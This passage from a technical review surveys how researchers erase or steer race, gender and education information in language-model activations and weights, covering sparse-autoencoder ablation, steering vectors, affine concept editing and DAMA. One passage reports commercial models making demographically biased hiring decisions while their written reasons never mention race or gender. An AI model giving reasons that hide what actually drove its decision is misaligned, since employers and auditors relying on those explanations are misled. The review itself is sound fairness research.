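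Most of that leakage was non-linear, so the theorem does not explain it. Some of the linear leakage arose because He and colleagues fitted the eraser to one set of images and tested it on another. When they fitted LEACE to the released images, a linear classifier given the diagnosis reached only 0.564 in one diagnosis group and 0.530 in the other, so the leakage that is unavoidable under the theorem was small in this case.

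TC-LEACE, the paper's alternative, targets conditional leakage. It removes the average difference that a tube makes to the embedding, both among patients with a collapsed lung and among those without one, but leaves whatever the diagnosis itself reveals about the tube. TC-LEACE avoided about three-quarters of the loss in linear diagnostic performance that LEACE caused, with almost the same conditional leakage. It would still score worse on an ordinary audit, because the tube is easier to predict from the embedding alone.

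Subtracting too much can even create leakage. He and colleagues tried subtracting from the embeddings the overall average difference between patients with and without a tube. Much of that difference reflects the diagnosis, so the subtraction pushed apart patients with the same diagnosis. For neural networks, the AUC within diagnosis groups was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than before any erasure.

TC-LEACE needs enough examples of the rare combinations. Its estimate for patients with a tube but no collapsed lung relied on about 100 images. In tests on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, it clearly reduced the loss in task performance only when the attributes were strongly associated. Across all pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

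### Switching off shared features in Gemma-2-9B

Unlike a correlation in the data, sharing is something researchers can test by switching off parts of the model. Shan and Mueller gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight words, either names or professions, and asked it to write a label after each word. They used 41 professions and 400 names, with 50 names for each combination of four races and two genders. Recognising names was the control, because an intervention that removes stereotypes about professions should leave that ability intact.

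They measured stereotyping as

skew = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / R(c)],

where P(c) is the share of answers that give a profession the label c, and R(c) is a reference share. For race and gender, the reference is an equal share for every group. For education, it is the actual distribution in each profession according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Shan and Mueller chose 100 sparse-autoencoder features per layer and set them to zero. They compared several ways of choosing. Attribution estimates how much the probability of the model's answer would change without a feature. Correlation selects features whose activity tracks a label, whether or not they affect the answer. A further method uses only features that attribution and correlation both select. The results for race were:

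| How they chose the features | Name recognition | Skew in professions |
|---|---|---|
| None switched off | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Attribution, names | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Attribution, professions | 94.3% | 0.700 |
| Correlation, names | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Correlation, professions | 81.1% | 1.011 |
| Selected by both methods, names | 95.1% | 1.784 |

Removing the features chosen by attribution reduced the skew and mostly preserved name recognition, while removing those chosen by correlation did not reduce the skew. The paper's main text reports a minimal improvement from removing the correlation features found with the profession task, but its full results show that the skew rose by 11% and name recognition fell sharply. Features that track race therefore do not necessarily cause stereotypes about race, and removing them can reduce the model's knowledge without making it fairer.

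The averages also hide large differences between professions. Attribution for race reduced the skew for sheriffs, engineers, cashiers and developers, but increased it for janitors and carpenters. For gender, the average skew across 41 professions fell from 0.686 to 0.644, and nearly all of that improvement came from cooks, CEOs and supervisors. Their skew fell by a total of 1.67, which lowers the average by 0.041. Most other professions did not change.

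### Why removing education features made bias worse

For education, the ranking of the two methods reversed. Correlation reduced the skew from 1.692 to 1.172, but attribution increased it by 75.5%, to 2.969. Without the features that attribution selected, Gemma defaulted to "Bachelor" for most professions, which Shan and Mueller call prior collapse. The share of answers giving teachers a bachelor's degree rose from 75% to 100%. For counsellors, the answers changed from 75% master's degrees to 86% bachelor's degrees.

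A plausible explanation is that these features carried information about what each profession requires. For race and gender, the target was an equal distribution, so losing information about a profession could bring the answers closer to it. For education, the target differed by profession, and the model needed that information to reach it.

The skew fell, but not every answer improved. With the correlation features removed, 29% of answers gave lawyers only a bachelor's degree, although American lawyers normally need a law degree. The samples are also small. Each profession appeared about eight times, so one changed answer shifts that profession's distribution by about 12 percentage points.

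Switching off features for one attribute also changed the skew for others. Switching off the correlation features for education lowered the gender skew by 4% but raised the race skew by 3%. Switching off the attribution features for education lowered both by more than 9% but made the education skew much worse.

### What the shared features do

The features that attribution selected for race and gender responded to dates, numbers, technical terms and programming syntax. Shan and Mueller interpret them as markers of formality, which the model associates with competence and therefore with certain groups. Some of these features may instead help produce the list, since the prompts require a strict format of words, hyphens and new lines.

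Two further results fit this second reading. When Shan and Mueller asked for the label before the word, every race intervention increased the race skew and reduced name recognition. If the features encoded stereotypes independently of the format, reversing the order should have mattered less. Attribution also made the output less fluent, raising perplexity by about 30% on average, although the best race intervention raised it by only 3.4%.

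The gender result has better support outside the lists. Shan and Mueller also used Winogender, a test of which person a pronoun refers to, with 240 sentences that contradict an occupational stereotype. Selecting features by attribution raised accuracy on these sentences from 69.6% to 79.6%, and accuracy on the whole test also rose slightly. But the other selection methods reached 78.3% to 78.9% on the same sentences, so the choice of features made little difference.

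### A racial difference with no race feature

In the Gemma-2-9B study, sparse autoencoders found features that changed the model's bias. But *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) looked for race features in a newer model and found none, although race clearly affected that model's activations.

Gemma-3-12B received 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or White name. It approved 27.1% of the applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with White names, and its decisions differed in only 22 pairs. Inside the model, however, the average difference between the paired activations grew from layer to layer. Its length reached about 1,200 just before the last layer, then dropped to about 8.

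To test whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of it to the activations (steering). For 32 approved applications with White names, they pushed the activations towards the Black average at layers 18 to 24. At the highest strength, nearly all the approvals became denials. Pushing applications with Black names towards the White average had little effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, by contrast, decisions for Black names changed more. Llama-3.1-8B stopped giving coherent answers.

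These results show that the direction can influence a decision, but not that it normally does. The racial difference was only about 1% of the size of a typical activation. The highest strength multiplied it by 40, to roughly 40% of the activation's size, which is far more than a name produces.

Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the test with differences between names of the same race, which flipped far fewer decisions. But those differences were much shorter and the multipliers were the same, so the pushes were weaker. A better comparison would use random vectors of the same length as the racial difference. The asymmetry is some evidence that the racial push did more than disrupt the model, since the opposite push should disrupt it about as much.

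The sparse autoencoders at layers 12, 24, 31 and 41 had about 16,000 features each. For each feature, Tripathy and Buckmann estimated how much its activity differed by race after accounting for credit score, income and the other details of the application. None of the features that differed most had a meaning related to race, even at layer 24, where steering worked.

Tripathy and Buckmann made a 12-billion-parameter model discriminate with a small amount of training. They used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They trained only 5,888 parameters in one layer, using 500 pairs of applications, for less than a dollar. The adapted model denied applicants with Black names far more often than those with White names.

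The paper describes this as activating a latent bias, but the training rewarded denying applicants with Black names and leaving decisions for those with White names unchanged. The result shows that the model represents the difference between the names accessibly enough for a tiny adapter to use, but it doesn't show that the model was already inclined against Black applicants. If an adapter trained to deny applicants with White names worked equally well, that would suggest that the adapters were using accessible information about the names rather than a specific bias.

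### Race and ethnicity neurons

*Tracing the Latent Threads* examines individual neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. The researchers trained probes to predict which group a text was about, then searched the last four layers for neurons whose vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's. They then checked which words each neuron's vector makes more likely and kept only the neurons whose words clearly matched the group.

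The neurons combined race with many other kinds of information. In Llama, one neuron for Asian identity promoted "China" and "Beijing", while another promoted Chinese surnames such as "Huang" and "Wang". Neurons for Native Americans promoted words about colonisation in all three models. A Qwen neuron for Black identity promoted "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation". Many of the neurons were also unselective. In Llama and Qwen, those for Latino identity were most active on texts about Latinos. However, neurons for Asian and Native American identity often responded weakly to texts about their own group.

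The researchers then asked the models to infer patients' race from sentences in clinical notes that mentioned only a language or country. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen made the same mistake 27 times, and Mistral's most common error was labelling White patients as Black, which it did 16 times. To correct these errors, the researchers forced the neurons for the wrong label to be strongly negative.

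Neurons found with explicit mentions of race worked best. At the lowest strength, the wrong label disappeared in all three models, and the share of correct answers rose to 100% in Qwen, 75% in Mistral and about 80% in Llama. Using neurons found with indirect cues left many of the errors in place, even in Llama, where these neurons had been more active. At the highest strength, 63% of Qwen's answers no longer gave a usable label.

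This success may come simply from blocking a word. The neurons were in the last layers and directly promoted words such as "Asian", and the prompt offered only three answers. Blocking "Asian" leaves "White" and "Black", so a White patient is likely to get the right label even if the model's inference has not changed. The researchers ran this test on patients whom the models had misclassified, so it doesn't show whether the models could still identify Asian patients.

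### Distributed encoding or inadequate tools

Tripathy and Buckmann offer two explanations for the missing race feature. Race may be truly distributed over many features, or their autoencoders may have been too small to isolate it.

An attribute can be distributed across many numbers in an activation and still be encoded as a single direction. The vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), for example, is one direction, but each of its four numbers accounts for only a quarter of its squared length. A researcher who inspected the numbers one at a time would see a spread-out encoding, while a linear probe would find the direction easily. The mortgage study fits this pattern, since steering used one direction per layer. Whether an attribute looks distributed depends on the units used to describe the activation, and neurons and autoencoder features are only two options.

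The neuron study gives some reason to expect that information about race is spread across many neurons, because the neurons for explicit and indirect mentions overlapped only partly. Race in ordinary text is also a mixture of names, places, languages and history, and there is no obvious reason for a model to combine these into one feature. But the study's method cannot measure how widely the information is spread. It covered only four layers and discarded neurons without a clear racial meaning, which are the ones that would mix race with other information the most. It would also miss neurons that contribute to race in non-linear ways.

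There are also good reasons to doubt the autoencoders, so the failure to find a race feature is weak evidence that none could exist. Autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations accurately. A difference 1% as long as the activation accounts for only about 0.01% of its squared length, so ignoring it barely increases the reconstruction error. Shan and Mueller had to leave Llama out of their feature experiments because the available autoencoders gave attribution scores that were zero or too low to use.

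Both explanations are probably partly right, but inadequate tools alone seem enough to explain the mortgage result. One could test this by training larger autoencoders on text rich in names, then switching off any race features they find. If switching off a few features removed most of the racial difference along the steering direction, the earlier tools were inadequate. If the difference shrank only gradually as hundreds of features were switched off, the encoding would be distributed, and removing it would probably disrupt other functions those features serve.

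## Changing activations while the model runs

Most of the erasers described so far edited activations before a separate classifier used them. Researchers can also edit activations while a language model produces an answer. The weights stay the same, so a company could switch the edit on when the model screens job applications and off when it gives medical advice.

### Three operations

Most of these edits apply one of three operations to an activation h, using a direction u of length 1 that represents the attribute:

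- Adding a steering vector gives h + αu, where α sets the strength.
- Projecting the direction out gives h − (h·u)u.
- Affine concept editing gives h − (h·u − b)u, where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average projections onto u.

Suppose the average projection h·u is 8 for women and 6 for men, so b is 7. The operations then have these effects along u:

| Operation | Women's average | Men's average | An activation at 9 |
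|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Add −1 × u | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Project u out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move to the midpoint | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Adding the same vector to every activation leaves the groups exactly as far apart as before. It can shift a model's answers, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti showed, but it doesn't remove the attribute. *FairSteer* (2025) adds the vector only when a linear classifier finds signs of bias in the activation.

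The other two operations both remove the difference along u, and their results differ only by the constant bu, so a newly trained probe would perform equally well on either. But the model's later layers were trained on projections around 7, and a projection of 0 may be unlike any they received.

Researchers usually take u from the difference between the two groups' average activations, which requires labelling each text by group. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) avoids these labels by weighting each prompt's activation by how strongly the model favours words for one gender over the other.

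### Anti-bias prompts that stop working

A simpler way to reduce bias is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how well this works in hiring. They took 111 real CVs from information technology, varied the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement of fair hiring principles.

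In the simple version of the test, the four open-weight models had racial gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. The gaps reached 12 points across all settings, and 15 with particular instructions.

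All these gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. They were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted the language about diversity from Meta's page, which suggests that this language did not cause them.

When the commercial models had to give their reasons before answering, the gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasons never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's demographic details changed, so an employer who read the reasons would not have noticed the bias.

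As in the hiring test of Fuentes and Mueller, high acceptance rates in the simple test may have hidden some of the bias that seemed to appear with the company details. Gemma-2 27B accepted 95.2% of candidates in the simple test but 79.6% in the realistic one, and Mistral's rate fell from 86.9% to 39.7%.

### Moving race and gender to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks then applied affine concept editing to the open-weight models. The edit has four steps:

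1. Run the model on a separate set of artificial decision scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions. At each layer, average the activations over all tokens for each group.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, and rescale the vector to length 1. This gives u.
3. Compute b, the midpoint between the two groups' average projections onto u.
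4. While the model reads the real CVs and answers, move the projection of every token's activation to b at every layer. Do this for race and for gender.

After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5 points. This held when the prompt included Meta's details and when it combined General Motors' details with the instruction to accept only the top 10%.

The edit also worked on a cue that the artificial scenarios had not used to signal race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network. The colleges were either historically Black (Howard and Morehouse) or had mostly White students (Georgetown and Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit reduced this gap to a low level.

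Colleges also differ in prestige and academic focus, so race may not explain the whole of the original gap. Karvonen and Marks argue that race is the likely cause because editing the model along a race direction learned from other data reduced the gap. This is reasonable, but an edit at every layer might make a model less sensitive to many details of a CV. Repeating the test with random directions would help rule that out.

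Because step 2 divides by standard deviations, the edit can leave part of the difference between the group averages in place. Suppose the averages differ by (2, 1) and the two numbers have standard deviations of 2 and 1. Dividing gives (1, 1), and removing that direction leaves a difference of (0.5, −0.5). By the theorem behind LEACE, a new linear probe could then still predict the group better than chance. The edit's success therefore shows that the models' decisions largely stopped depending on race and gender, which matters more for hiring, but it doesn't show that the information was gone.

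### What the edit costs

Projecting the directions out, instead of moving activations to the midpoint, worked in early trials on Gemma-2 and Mistral. It left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suspect that this is related to Gemma-3's unusually large activations. The midpoint edit avoided the breakdown, but it still affected Gemma-3 more than the other models:

| Model | MMLU score | Acceptance rate, simple test | Acceptance rate, realistic test |
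|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the realistic test primarily to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point gap between two equally sized groups by raising the lower group's acceptance rate would increase the overall rate by only 6 points. Closing both a racial gap and a gender gap of that size this way would add at most 12 points, but the rate rose by 13.5. The edit probably also made the model more lenient, which is a problem for an employer with few openings even if the model treats all groups alike.

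The study covered only Black and White candidates and only men and women. One of the anti-bias instructions told the models to ignore age, but Karvonen and Marks did not vary candidates' ages or build an age direction. The method may not extend easily to age, because the midpoint between "young" and "old" could represent a middle-aged person instead of someone whose age is unknown.

They also explored whether an auditor could use a model's internals to detect bias before it appears in decisions. In the simple test, they ranked sparse-autoencoder features by their estimated effect on the model's choice between yes and no. Models with more race and gender features near the top tended to be more biased in the realistic test. But the researchers had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and they could not reliably predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

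### Searching for a race subspace

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with transfer. They tested two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, on artificial applications to 20 universities and 40 jobs. Each listed a few qualifications and a name suggesting that the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White.

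Their bias score measures how much the model's decisions vary across the four kinds of name when the qualifications are the same. It is the standard deviation of the four decisions, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, averaged over all sets of qualifications and multiplied by 100. The score is 0 if race never changes a decision, and it can't exceed 50.

Anti-bias prompts failed here too. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score in hiring from 8.55 to 20.34, and several stronger instructions made it reject everyone. Rejecting everyone gives a perfect bias score, so the score means little without the acceptance rate.

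Instead of subtracting group averages, Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search. This method looks for a subspace, meaning a set of directions and all their combinations, that carries race from one applicant to another when researchers swap its contents:

1. Take two applicants, such as Scott, who has good grades, and Deandre, who has poor ones.
2. Give the model Scott's qualifications under Deandre's name. Its answer is the goal.
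3. Run the model on the two original applications. At one layer and token, replace the part of Scott's activation that lies in a candidate subspace with the same part of Deandre's, and let the model finish.
4. Adjust the subspace by gradient descent so that the answers match the goals as often as possible over many such pairs.
5. Test the subspace on new pairs.

In symbols, step 3 replaces Scott's activation with

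P⊥h(Scott) + Ph(Deandre),

where P keeps the part of an activation inside the subspace and P⊥ keeps the rest. The search worked best at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. For Gemma, the swap produced the intended answer for 85% of new pairs in admissions and 84% in hiring. LLaMA's best figure was about 72%.

To reduce bias, Nguyen and Tan either replaced the contents of the subspace with their average over applicants of all races, or deleted them:

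| Model and task | Bias score before | After averaging | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.54 | 5.75 | 2.60 |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.55 | 5.31 | 0 (rejects everyone) |
| LLaMA, admissions | 14.20 | 9.58 | 9.48 |
| LLaMA, hiring | 26.79 | 37.84 | 0 (rejects everyone) |

Averaging reduced Gemma's bias by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring, and raised its acceptance rate by at most 5 percentage points. In LLaMA's admissions decisions, averaging reduced the bias but also reversed its direction between Asian and White applicants. The model accepted 56% of Asian applicants and 50.5% of White applicants before the change, and 50% of Asian applicants and 56% of White applicants after it. Deletion was riskier, probably for the same reason that projecting directions out broke Gemma-3.

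### Why one edit transferred and the other did not

Nguyen and Tan then learned a subspace in one setting and used it in another. With averaging, Gemma's results were:

| Learned on | Used on | Bias score | Change in acceptance, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Hiring | 7.28 → 2.67 | +4.3 |
| Hiring | Admissions | 11.91 → 8.32 | +0.4 |
| Applications in prose | Applications as a list | 9.50 → 3.11 | −37.2 |
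| Applications as a list | Applications in prose | 10.94 → 6.44 | +2.1 |
| Race implied by name | Race stated | 22.32 → 4.83 | +20.5 |
| Race stated | Race implied by name | 12.04 → 4.41 | +12.4 |

Some of these results are weaker than they look. In the transfer from prose to lists, the bias score fell because Gemma accepted only about 4% of applicants, down from 41%. When the application stated the applicant's race, replacing the entire activation with an average worked about as well as replacing the race subspace. Even the transfer from admissions to hiring is less impressive than it seems, because deleting a random subspace of the same size reduced the score to 3.95. No transfer worked for LLaMA.

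The prose and list prompts also differed in more than layout. The prose prompt gave Gemma a university acceptance rate of 1%, while the list prompt gave 20%. The failure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a trivial format change alters how a model represents race.

Much of the contrast with Karvonen and Marks probably arises because the two studies chose what to edit differently. Distributed alignment search can find any subspace that produces the right decisions. The model is about to answer at the last token, so the subspace there may include part of its tendency to say yes or no in that particular task. The subspace had 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, which left plenty of room for this. Karvonen and Marks found their directions by averaging over many scenarios, without training on decisions, so differences specific to one scenario tended to cancel out. They also removed only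 one direction per attribute at each layer.

They also edited every token at every layer. Like concept scrubbing, this can remove differences that later layers rebuild. Nguyen and Tan edited one token at one layer, after the model had done much of its processing. They also used much smaller models, which may represent race less consistently.

The two studies also measured bias differently. Karvonen and Marks compared interview rates for Black and White applicants, while Nguyen and Tan counted the decisions that flipped when the name changed. Suppose changing the name flips ten decisions out of 100, five in favour of Black applicants and five in favour of White ones. Karvonen and Marks would find no gap because the interview rates are equal, but Nguyen and Tan's score would include all ten flips. Karvonen and Marks's edit could therefore leave some of the individual unfairness that Nguyen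 and Tan's score detects.

None of these differences clearly explains the result on its own. Applying the midpoint edit to Nguyen and Tan's applications, first at one layer and then at every layer, would show how much the choice of layers matters. Whatever the explanation, an edit that works only after retraining for each prompt would be of little use to an employer whose prompts change weekly.

### Recommendations that diverge after erasure

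Equal activations do not guarantee equal outputs. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, gave language models a user's favourite films, books or games and asked for ten recommendations. They then changed only one sentence, for example from "The user is a woman" to "The user is a man", and compared both the activations and the recommendations.

For gender, they took the difference between the two groups' average activations and projected it out at the five layers where the averages differed most. The table gives the distance between the activations for the two versions of a prompt, and the distance between the two lists, where 0 means identical lists:

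| Model and data | Distance between activations | Distance between lists |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.0032 → 0.0019 | 0.381 → 0.588 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.0068 → 0.0009 | 0.400 → 0.499 |
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.0011 → 0.0001 | 0.359 → 0.764 |

In all three cases, the activations became more alike and the recommendations became less alike. The paper also extrapolates figures for race and age from the gender results, so these figures provide no separate evidence about age.

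Lu and colleagues suggest that removing the direction destabilised the models, and that gender also affects recommendations by other routes. Both seem plausible. They set the projection to zero, the same operation that disabled Gemma-3. They edited only five layers, and only while the model processed the prompt, so other layers could still pick up the user's gender.

Instability alone could produce the longer distances. A model writes its list one title at a time, so a small disturbance early on can change everything that follows. Changing an irrelevant detail of the prompt after the edit could help separate instability from gender bias. If the lists diverged just as much, the edit would have damaged the recommender without making it more sensitive to gender. Repeating the experiment with the midpoint edit would also help.

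Even before any edit, the distance between a user's activations poorly predicted the distance between the lists. The average rank correlation between the two distances ranged from 0.04 to 0.22, depending on the attribute and the kind of recommendation. An auditor therefore can't substitute one distance for the other.

### Predicting when a steering vector will fail

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) examined the activations used to build steering vectors for warning signs that a vector would not work. He used 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour, such as whether it prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. For each behaviour, he subtracted Llama-2-7B-Chat's activation after the opposite answer from its activation after the answer that matched the behaviour, and averaged the differences over 250 questions.

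In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested these vectors on 500 new questions per behaviour. Adding the vectors had the intended effect on average, but for about a third of the questions it made the answer matching the behaviour less likely relative to the other answer. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

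Changing the prompts did not solve the problem. Braun built vectors with seven kinds of prompt, some of which included instructions or worked examples. The vectors often pointed in quite different directions, but no kind of prompt was clearly best, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind were usually hard to steer with the others.

One warning sign is disagreement between the individual differences. If two differences of length 1 point the same way, their average also has length 1. If they are at right angles, their average has length 0.71 and fits neither of them well. In Braun's data, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences were equally long, a typical one would be about 60 degrees from the steering vector in the first case and more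 than 75 degrees in the second. So even for the most steerable behaviours, the individual differences are far from sharing a single direction.

The other warning sign is overlap between the two sets of activations along the steering vector. Braun measured the distance between the sets' means relative to their spread, and found that behaviours with more overlap were harder to steer. For one behaviour that was hard to steer, the sets overlapped along the steering vector, but other linear classifiers could still separate them completely. Steering can therefore be unreliable even when a probe is highly accurate, because the probe may use whichever direction best separates the sets, while steering adds the difference between their means.

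Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

‖m₁ − m₂‖² / (V₁ + V₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the mean activations of the two sets and V₁ and V₂ are their total variances. Its correlation with the effect of steering was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 within each model.

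They also created artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of a feature. In these activations, the ratio closely tracked how well the difference of means recovered that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91), but it was almost unrelated to how much the directions of different features overlapped. This suggests that steering vectors often fail because researchers estimate the direction badly, although a correlation in artificial data can't establish the cause in real models.

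These predictors come from multiple-choice questions about a model's own behaviour, not from its representation of a user. They also concern added vectors, and Braun and colleagues are unsure whether they apply to affine concept editing. Researchers could still easily check a social attribute for the first warning sign. For age, they could measure how the activation changes when a user states an age, mentions a pension or refers to grandchildren, and compare the directions of those changes. If the directions differ, a single age direction will probably miss some of the cues.

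## Changing the weights: model editing and targeted fine-tuning

A fixed projection hides an attribute in every prompt unless someone turns the projection off. Training could in principle teach a model to ignore age when screening job applicants but use it when giving medical advice.

This is possible because attention and the MLPs read the residual stream through weight matrices. Ignoring the rescaling step, projecting a direction out of the stream at every layer has the same effect as replacing each reading matrix W with WP, where P is the projection. Every part of the model then loses access to that direction. Training can adjust each matrix separately, so it could weaken the link between "nurse" and "she" while other parts of the model still read the gender of someone called Mr Jones. A probe would still find gender in the activations, but the model would no longer use it to predict who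 is a nurse.

Training does not guarantee this outcome, because a change that works only on prompts similar to the training examples can reduce the loss just as well.

### DAMA: a projection built into the weights

Researchers can also edit weights directly, without ordinary training. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, did this with a method called DAMA. They gave LLaMA models unfinished sentences about people in various professions and fitted the equation

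P(he) − P(she) = a·(stereotype score) + c·(factual score) + b.

Both scores run from −1 (female) to 1 (male). As in the later SPLINCE experiment, "plumber" has a high stereotype score and "waiter" a high factual score. In LLaMA 7B, a was 0.235, so the difference between the two probabilities was 23.5 percentage points higher for a completely male-stereotyped profession than for a neutral one.

To find where this effect arises, Limisiewicz and colleagues added noise to the tokens that name the profession. They then restored the original output of one MLP at a time and measured how much of the effect came back. The clearest effects were in the first few layers, at the profession itself, and in layers 18 to 25, at the last token. They chose to edit the upper layers, which seemed to carry less information about factual gender. For each layer, the edit has four steps:

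1. Collect the vectors u that enter the MLP's output matrix W at the last token of each prompt.
2. Use gradient descent to find the MLP outputs that would make the model continue with "he", "she" or "they".
3. Find the directions in Wu that vary most closely with those outputs. In LLaMA 7B, they used 256 directions.
4. Replace W with PW, where P deletes these directions.

DAMA does not change the model's size or speed. However, it is still a linear projection, and it acts only on the outputs of some MLPs. Attention and the unedited MLPs can still add information to the residual stream along the deleted directions.

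The table shows the results, along with a LoRA baseline. Lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Stereotype effect (a) | Factual effect (c) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, DAMA | 0.235 → −0.005 | 0.320 → 0.038 | 26.1 → 28.9 |
| LLaMA 13B, DAMA | 0.270 → 0.148 | 0.351 → 0.222 | 19.8 → 21.0 |
| LLaMA 30B, DAMA | 0.265 → 0.105 | 0.343 → 0.172 | 20.5 → 19.6 |
| LLaMA 65B, DAMA | 0.249 → 0.185 | 0.316 → 0.251 | 19.5 → 20.1 |
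| LLaMA 7B, LoRA | 0.235 → 0.144 | 0.320 → 0.261 | 26.1 → 51.1 |

In the 7B model, DAMA eliminated the stereotype effect but also 88% of the factual effect. LoRA kept most of the factual effect, but it nearly doubled perplexity and lowered accuracy on a set of science questions from 57.2% to 45.6%.

The edit also had less effect on tests that differ from the prompts used to fit it. On WinoBias, the 7B model was originally 40.3 percentage points more accurate when a sentence fitted a stereotype than when it contradicted one, and the edit reduced this gap only to 31.5 points. The edited model no longer relied on stereotypes when continuing a sentence with "he" or "she", but it still relied on them to decide whom a pronoun referred to.

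### 2DAMA: protecting factual gender

*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025), by the same researchers, tries to keep the factual effect. It first replaces step 3 with LEACE, which doesn't require choosing the number of directions in advance. The full method, 2DAMA, also uses 13 pairs of words such as "king" and "queen" to measure how strongly each direction varies with factual gender. It leaves a direction unchanged if the factual signal is much stronger than the stereotype signal.

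They also proved that LEACE alone would leave the factual signal intact if the two signals lay in orthogonal directions and were independent given the activation. They think this independence is unlikely in practice because the model probably learned the two signals together.

In one layer of Llama 2 13B, 2DAMA erased 712 directions and spared 12. Across the edited layers, it removed about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes and between 54% and 69% of the covariance with factual gender. Limisiewicz and colleagues conclude that the model encodes factual gender strongly in a few directions and stereotypes weakly across hundreds. The data may explain part of this difference, because the researchers filled the same 11 sentence templates with 219 professions for stereotypes but only 26 words for factual gender. The 2,409 stereotype prompts can therefore vary in many more ways than the 286 factual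 gender prompts.

| Model | Effect | Original | DAMA | DAMA with LEACE | 2DAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 0.234 | 0.144 | 0.118 | 0.128 |
| Llama 2 7B | Factual | 0.311 | 0.205 | 0.171 | 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 0.244 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 0.119 |
| Llama 2 13B | Factual | 0.322 | 0.160 | 0.159 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 0.262 | 0.069 | 0.084 | 0.140 |
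| Llama 3 8B | Factual | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.157 | 0.209 |

2DAMA kept more of the factual effect than DAMA with LEACE in every model, but it also kept more of the stereotype effect. In Llama 2 13B, the stereotype effect was 62% as large as the factual effect under DAMA with LEACE and 58% as large under 2DAMA, a small gain in selectivity. In Llama 3 8B, the ratio rose from 54% to 67%, so 2DAMA's protection mostly weakened the edit in that model.

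The 13B results also show that the activations and the output are only loosely connected. 2DAMA removed about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes in the edited layers, but about half of the stereotype effect on pronouns remained. Presumably, the remaining effect came from the rest of the network or from information that the edited layers encoded non-linearly.

Limisiewicz and colleagues also edited a translation model and tested whether it gave professions the right grammatical gender. An edit fitted to German prompts reduced the gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences from 26.3 to 15.1 points in Czech and from 10.2 to 4.0 in Russian, so these languages seem to share some of what the edit removes. But the edit increased another kind of gender bias in Czech, where the gap between male and female professionals grew from 2.1 to 21.6 points.

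### BiasUnlearn: forgetting stereotypes without reversing them

Fine-tuning can change a model in more ways than a projection can. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) adapts a technique for making models forget private or copyrighted text. Its method, BiasUnlearn, trains a LoRA adapter on StereoSet, a collection of stereotypes about gender, profession, race and religion. A typical item offers three words to complete "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys": "soft" (stereotypical), "determined" (counter-stereotypical) and "fish" (meaningless).

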